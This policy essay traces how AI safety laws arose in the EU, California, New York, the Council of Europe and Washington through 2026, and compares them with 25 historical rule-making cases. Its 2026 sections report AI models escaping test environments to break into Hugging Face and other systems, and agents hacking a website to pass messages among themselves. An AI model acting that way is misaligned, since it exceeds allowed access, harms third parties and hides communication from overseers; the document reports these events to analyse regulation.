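The same amendment banned AI tools made for "nudification". In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made it produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not address such images, but the Parliament and the member states added the ban within months. The regulation's preamble cites the "widespread use" of such systems and an "urgent need" to act. The ban also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and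 lack reasonable safeguards. It has applied since 2 December, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The nudification ban supports the view that visible harm speeds up lawmaking. Negotiators were already amending the act, so they had a bill ready, as Congress did after the 1937 poisonings. But the amendment also postponed some duties that address discrimination in hiring and lending, which is a real harm too, and kept the original date for duties on systemic risk, which is still mostly hypothetical. It therefore doesn't show that lawmakers protect people only from harms that have already happened. Cost and readiness explain this pattern better. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies across the economy and depend on unfinished standards, while the rules for the most capable models affect a handful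 of developers, most of which had already signed a code.

### Two California bills

California's legislature passed a stricter bill on frontier models in August 2024. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

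Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this gave Wiener the go-ahead to try again. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 dropped the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals.

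| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 calculations |
| Developers covered | All developers of such models | All, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
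| Release of a model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | No general prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

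Penalties under SB 53 are much smaller than those proposed in SB 1047. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 could have fined the developer $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the AI Act.

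SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but its enacted text also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they must publish for managing catastrophic risks (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, though the company writes the promise and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may not silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Act could miss those models because its duties are tied to placing a model on the market.

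Most of these requirements place little burden on the leading companies. The statute notes that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee. The bill's history does not include an accident. Its findings refer to the expert report, testimony from legislative hearings and possible future dangers, so SB 53 is better evidence than the AI Act that a legislature can act on a forecast, although the requirements it adopted were modest.

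SB 53 also may not cover many near misses. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified, because they injured nobody and the company found no attempt at concealment. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it offers no protection against a president who misuses AI within the law.

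### New York's version

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language modelled on California's SB 53.

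The amended RAISE Act drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in one respect, because developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind anyone.

Both legislatures were willing to restrict the release of dangerous models before any disaster, but in both states the governor was the obstacle. This fits the research Signé reviews on the importance of vetoes. A disaster might have changed the outcome, but so might a different governor or a less costly bill.

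### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the United States, which signed under President Joe Biden. China and Russia have not signed.

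Only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. More than two years after governments adopted it, the treaty is still not in force.

The treaty addresses the abuse of power more directly than the other laws do. Its members must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also assess whether to ban uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights or democracy, but the treaty doesn't require them to ban any.

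Exemptions remove much of the treaty's remaining scope. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this last provision a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because the exemption rests on the assumption that such activities will respect human rights law and democratic institutions. But a government claiming the exemption would usually be the first to judge whether it had met that condition. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the caveats raised "serious questions" about whether anyone could enforce the convention.

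For private companies, each government can either apply the principles of the Council of Europe treaty directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU said it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what European law already required of frontier developers. Members must report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the treaty sets no penalties. The treaty could matter most in a country that joins without an AI law of its own, but no such country has ratified it.

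### Efforts to override or loosen the laws

American state laws also face opposition from the federal government, which can override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In an executive order on 11 December, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

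An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can set one aside. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute that would override many state rules. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but a federal law could displace it, even if that law set weaker rules or none. The argument that a national standard should come first has some merit, because 50 different sets of rules would be expensive for smaller companies, but it would be more persuasive if the federal bills contained duties as strong as those they would replace.

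The EU also faces pressure from Washington. Soares reports that President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The AI Office may therefore hesitate to impose large fines on American frontier developers, or the Commission may be tempted to offer leniency in trade talks. The first fine under the act, or the first decision not to impose one after a clear breach, will be better evidence of the act's durability than its text is.

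Lawmakers can easily loosen an early rule, as the European delay shows. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act and about eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. It used the ordinary legislative procedure both times, and California could repeal SB 53 by an ordinary statute. The AI laws have no protection like the Antarctic Treaty's, which makes withdrawal slow and difficult. The companies these laws restrain are also growing richer and more important to their governments every year.

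## The alarm of 2026 in Washington and at the United Nations

At the start of 2026, Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House was trying to override the states' laws. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No deaths have been reported from these incidents. The American response is the most direct test so far of whether near misses with AI are enough to produce binding rules.

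### An old law and a new model

Policy in Washington had started to change before any of the break-ins became public. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate from then on, above all among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

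The administration was still hesitant. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, it invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony for an executive order in late May and then abruptly postponed it. On 2 June, President Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", calls for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement.

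Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using its existing export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The company thought the order might rest on a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. In a statement reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute.

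Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

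For 18 days, a leading developer was under an unwanted legal restriction that no disaster had preceded. This counts against the strict claim that governments never bind powerful actors in advance. But the restriction was an order to one company, and other developers could not learn from it what they had to do. The officials who imposed it could also lift it whenever they chose. Export controls govern who receives a technology, so they would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally.

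A government that can withdraw a company's main product overnight, without publishing a standard, could also use the threat of doing so to obtain favours or punish a critic. There is no evidence that this happened in June, but preventing such abuse is one purpose of a statutory process.

The administration also used informal pressure. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the voluntary framework works as a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how officials use it.

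### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that its models had been reckless in discounting evidence that the systems they entered were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

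Two bipartisan bills reached the House on 23 July. Representatives Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, sponsored the first, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to The Framework (2026), a newsletter on AI policy. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. Its sponsors introduced it within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident very probably prompted it.

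The incident had much less to do with the second bill, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill's main provisions to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from early June, so it would probably have appeared that summer anyway. But the break-in did affect what its supporters wanted to put in it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, asked for new language on containing models during tests. Similarly, the poisonings of 1937 led Congress to add a requirement for safety evidence to a drug bill it had been debating for years.

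*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes how the July version would work. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private organisations to verify compliance. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, a term that includes any "loss of control". This would make the bill better than California's SB 53 at recording near misses.

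Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was less convinced that Congress needed to act and said existing cyber law was likely sufficient. His opinion carries weight because his company was the victim. He also has a commercial interest in light regulation, since licensing rules could burden the developers who share models on his platform.

One difficulty with his view is that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. It works well against a criminal who directs a model at a target, but poorly against a developer whose model attacked somebody during a test when no employee intended it to.

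### Warnings from inside the companies

The alarm grew in September as more incidents came to light. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had hacked a German website in May and used it to leave one another messages. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes the report that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Legislatures cannot respond to near misses that are kept secret, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 also showed.

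Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that he complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information about the company's models. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said it had already published a detailed report.

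Senators were negotiating their own bill, which Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected within days. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders to hold a vote on a different bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

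Outside groups acted as what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, trying to use the alarm to press for regulation. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

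Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that the biggest AI companies were themselves "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). They may have been truly afraid, or wanted to shape the rules early, or both. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but the texts that companies circulate offer some evidence.

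In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim writes for Transformer, a newsletter that openly favours strong rules. The draft fits Anthropic's request in June for a fixed legal process in place of sudden orders, but a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that leaves it more freedom.

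### The Security Council meets on AI

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people could lose control of the future to AI. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), both wanted governments to set safeguards and to prevent any single company or country from concentrating the power of AI. Amodei also asked for a ban on letting AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common testing standards.

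Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the world could not ignore the companies "because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 in 2027, when Britain leads the group, and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 cannot make law, but its leaders backed the bank capital standards that national authorities later made binding. Miliband's plan could therefore lead to enforceable rules without a treaty.

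The United States rejected new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Trump had told the UN the day before that he would reject efforts to control the technology. Since the United States has a veto, the Security Council could not have adopted binding limits even if every other member had wanted them.

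China did not ask for binding limits either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models. A rule controlling access to the most capable models would be hard to reconcile with that position, because anyone can run an open model once its developer has published the weights.

Before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks with Beijing on a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). It would resemble the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow or the convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. Judging by those precedents, the two governments could agree on it fairly quickly,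 but it would not limit what either country builds.

The Council heard about near misses with AI, but AI may also have begun to kill without a human decision. Borenstein and Peltz quote Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, as saying that a Russian drone apparently chose its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. Governments are discussing such weapons in the separate talks in Geneva.

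### A ban, an accord and a blocked bill

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the most restrictive proposal of the year. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The plan he and Representative Greg Casar had announced earlier that month also included a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

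The White House preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September it reached an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill on government access to models before their release. Voluntary compliance had also made a law on gene splicing seem less urgent in 1977.

In October the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports its first deadlines, which were announced on 3 December. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards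 for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord is more specific than most earlier pledges, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But it sets no date for the auditors to finish, and the government cannot fine a company that misses a deadline. American power companies went further after Three Mile Island by founding one institute to inspect them all. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient.

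Internal safety teams are also weaker when their members' jobs are insecure. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them as believing that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Public promises can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission may act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertises an audit it never commissioned. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the commission was already investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. Both companies must answer the subpoenas, so this investigation, like the June export order, rests on binding law that predates the alarm.

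Campaigners also went to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. An injunction would bind the companies without a vote in any legislature, but the plaintiffs are asking a judge to interpret a general law very broadly.

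### One company's pause

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

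Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than hiring an auditor, but it probably has only a tiny effect on the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company's rivals can keep training while it waits. The 1974 moratorium on gene splicing worked better because almost every researcher in the field observed it.

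### Three bills in December

The strongest federal proposals appeared at the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how they would do this.

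| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Adam Schiff, Democrat, in the Senate | Lori Trahan, Democrat, in the House |
| Condition for release | Model must meet government safety standards | Government must approve the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
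| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to what the Trump administration already does informally, which makes the bill less radical than it sounds. A statute would add a legal basis that developers could read in advance, and a later president would find it harder to abandon than an informal practice.

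Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before they released them. That would cover the secret internal use that the EU's AI Act could miss. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, which the existing hacking statute is poorly suited to address. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, adds that violations would bring civil penalties and that the emergency power would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger".

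The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to address the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement.

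The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its duties would begin only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those duties would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. The 1938 drug law was a smaller administrative task because the FDA already had inspectors and chemists. The new regulator would need time to hire people who can test frontier models, so some delay is hard to avoid. The reporting duties could still start sooner than the standards.

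None of the three bills has passed, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors present it as a check on the industry, and Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". There has been much less debate about who would police the government. All three bills would give a department that answers to the president the power to stop a private company's model, and the SAFE AI Act would also place federal employees inside the companies. These powers could prevent a developer from gaining dangerous control, but a president who wanted that control could misuse them. Clear legal standards, appeals to the courts and reports to Congress would reduce this risk, and Jacobs and her cosponsors do promise "due process".

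### Incidents, capabilities or elections

Public opinion favoured AI rules well before the summer. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, after ChatGPT became popular but without any AI disaster. It stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025.

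Gallup asked in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question mentioned slower development but no drawbacks for jobs, prices or competition with China, so it probably overstated how firmly people would support a particular law. Hashim and colleagues summarise a new poll for Transformer, which finds that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. "Slowdown" could mean anything from a short delay to a ban.

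These figures suggest that the incidents had less effect on public opinion than on how much attention politicians paid to it. ABC News observed in September that members of both parties had long agreed on the need for guardrails, but that even narrow attempts at regulation had failed.

The bills' treatment of state laws shows more precisely what changed in Congress. The Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft of June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of this provision. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and one of its cosponsors still praised it for setting uniform standards in place of a patchwork of state ones (Rep. Obernolte's office). The Senate negotiators' draft in September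 would also have overridden state laws, but by December all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place.

The break-ins alone cannot explain this change, because the later disclosures and the November election also came in the two months between the Hugging Face break-in and the Senate draft. Democrats, who have mostly opposed overriding state laws, will take control of Congress in January. Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, so the bill may have lost its most important Republican by leaving state laws alone.

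The order of events suggests that the White House and Congress responded to different causes. White House officials responded first, to new capabilities, since they changed course after Mythos and before Hugging Face. The incidents then gave Congress specific problems to legislate on, such as containment, shutdown and liability for unintended attacks. The election changed who can schedule a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. In October she published six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)).

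Actual harm has not guaranteed action in Washington either. Criminals already use AI to impersonate people and defraud others. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would prohibit this, but in August it had not moved beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Congress did pass a bill in April 2025 that makes online platforms remove sexual deepfakes, so visible victims sometimes help get a law passed. But neither the deepfake law nor the fraud bill addresses the most capable models.

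By the first week of December, the alarm had produced no new federal statute on frontier models and no treaty. The legally binding measures, including the June export order and the trade commission's subpoenas, all relied on older laws. The accord, the use of auditors and Anthropic's pause are voluntary, so the companies can end them without breaking the law.

It is too early to call this a failure. Congress took about eight months to pass the drug law after the poisonings of 1937, and the nuclear powers took ten months to sign the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis. Only about five months have passed since the break-in at Hugging Face. But any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override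 him.

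## What the cases show when set side by side

The table below compares 25 attempts to adopt a binding rule. Nine followed mass harm of the kind the rule addressed (the first eight rows). The other 16 did not, although the test ban, the ban on bombs in orbit and the NPT all came after Hiroshima. Waiting times are counted from the first official warning or proposal to the adoption of the rule, and some of the starting points are debatable. For example, the table lists 46 years for the UN Charter, counted from the first Hague conference, but the wait would be six years if counted from the start of American planning in 1939.

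| Rule | Trigger | Years from first warning | What the strongest party gave up | How compliance was checked | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, 1919 | First World War | 20 | Nothing; the US stayed out | Members' own judgement | In force for others, then broken |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Second World War | 46 | Little that it could not veto | Security Council | Durable, but not enforced against the permanent five |
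| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No rule | Nothing | International ownership (proposed) | None |
| Accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | 7 | Secrecy about accidents | Neighbours' radiation monitors | In force |
| Swiss reactor amendment, 2015 | Fukushima | No rule | Nothing | Peer review (proposed) | None |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Not yet binding | Little | Non-punitive committee | Adopted |
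| Basel III, binding from 2013 | Financial crisis | 6 | Freedom to run banks on thin capital | National supervisors | Enforced, partly weakened |
| US drug laws, 1938 and 1962 | Poisonings; thalidomide | 5 and 3 | Sales without proof of safety, then of efficacy | FDA review before sale | Durable |
| Hague ban on gas shells, 1899 | Foresight | About 1 | An untried weapon | None | In force, broken in 1915 |
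| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Rival claims, shots at Hope Bay | 7 | Bases it did not need | Members' own inspections | Durable |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | 9 | All but underground tests | Distant instruments | Durable |
| Ban on bombs in orbit, 1967 | High-altitude test of 1962 | 5 | A weapon inferior to missiles | States' own intelligence | In force |
| NPT, 1968 | New nuclear powers | 10 | Nothing it already had | IAEA inspection of other states | Durable, partly enforced |
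| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Foresight | 4 | Weapons it no longer wanted | None | In force, but broken |
| Cambridge gene-splicing ordinance, 1977 | Conjecture | 4 | The riskiest experiments | City inspections | Durable |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Forecast, ozone hole | 13 | Half its CFC use | National reports, air sampling | Durable |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Expert forecast | 22 | A minor weapon its army wanted | States' own intelligence | Durable so far |
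| EU AI Act, 2024 | Forecast, ChatGPT | 3 | Release without risk controls | AI Office | In force, enforcement starting |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Forecast | 1 | Secrecy about safety plans | Reports to the state | In force |
| US gene-splicing bills, 1977–78 | Conjecture | No rule | Nothing | Licences (proposed) | None |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Foresight | No rule for the space powers | Nothing; they stayed out | None | In force for fewer than 20 states |
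| Autonomous weapons talks, from 2013 | Foresight | No rule yet | Nothing | None agreed | None |
| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2024 | Foresight | Not yet binding | Little | Members' own reports | Adopted |
| US frontier AI bills, 2026 | Break-ins during tests | No rule yet | Nothing | Outside or government testers (proposed) | None |

### Necessary, sufficient or faster

Eleven of the 16 attempts without prior mass harm led to a rule that bound its main targets. Six remain if we exclude the three nuclear rules, which Hiroshima may have prompted, and the bans on gas and germ weapons, each of which a major power broke. Three of those six, on blinding lasers, CFCs and gene splicing, stopped somebody from doing something they wanted to do and could have done. This refutes the strict claim that binding rules need a disaster.

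No great power in the table gave up something that it valued highly and could not replace, whether or not a disaster had come first. The United States, for example, kept a veto in the UN Security Council in 1945 and its atomic bombs in 1946.

A disaster did not guarantee binding rules. Of the nine attempts that followed mass harm, four failed to bind the states that mattered most, though one of them, the Pandemic Agreement, may still do so. Of the other five, the Charter exempts the strongest states from enforcement, and the Chernobyl conventions require little of any state. The remaining three are the bank capital rules and the two drug laws, which national authorities enforce against companies.

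The cases give more support to the claim that disasters only speed things up, although disasters shortened the last stage rather than the whole process. Among the rules that bound their main targets, the median wait was six years with mass harm and five without. But the stalled drug bill passed eight months after the poisonings of 1937, and the IAEA's guidelines became two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. The 1938 drug law is also a partial exception to the claim, because its requirement for safety evidence was in no earlier draft.

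### What the table leaves out

By this count, attempts without a disaster succeeded more often (11 of 16) than attempts after one (5 of 9). This is not good evidence that disasters make rules less likely, because the cases are ones that people remember or that bear on AI, not a random sample of the dangers governments have faced.

*International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) criticises research on treaties for the same fault. Most studies look for what existing treaties have in common, so they have no control group. A factor that is present almost everywhere can then look like a cause. For example, scholars often credit expert networks with bringing about environmental treaties, but such networks also worked on coral reefs, on which governments never opened negotiations.

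An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that governments faced 90 dangers, and that 60 of these caused a disaster:

| | Binding rule | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 12 | 48 |
| No disaster | 6 | 24 |

Governments adopted a binding rule in 20 per cent of cases with a disaster and in 20 per cent of cases without one, so adoption was no more likely after a disaster. Someone who studied only the 18 binding rules might conclude that disasters produce rules, because two-thirds of the 18 followed a disaster.

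Forgotten cases can also hide a real effect. If a historian found another 270 proposals that had failed without a disaster, the success rate without one would fall from 20 to 2 per cent, and disasters would seem to make a rule ten times as likely. Finding forgotten rules that were adopted without a disaster would raise that rate again. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, give the example of the American Acid Rain Program of 1990, which did not follow a crisis. They also acknowledge that their book, *Policy Shock*, mostly covers crises that led to new regulation.

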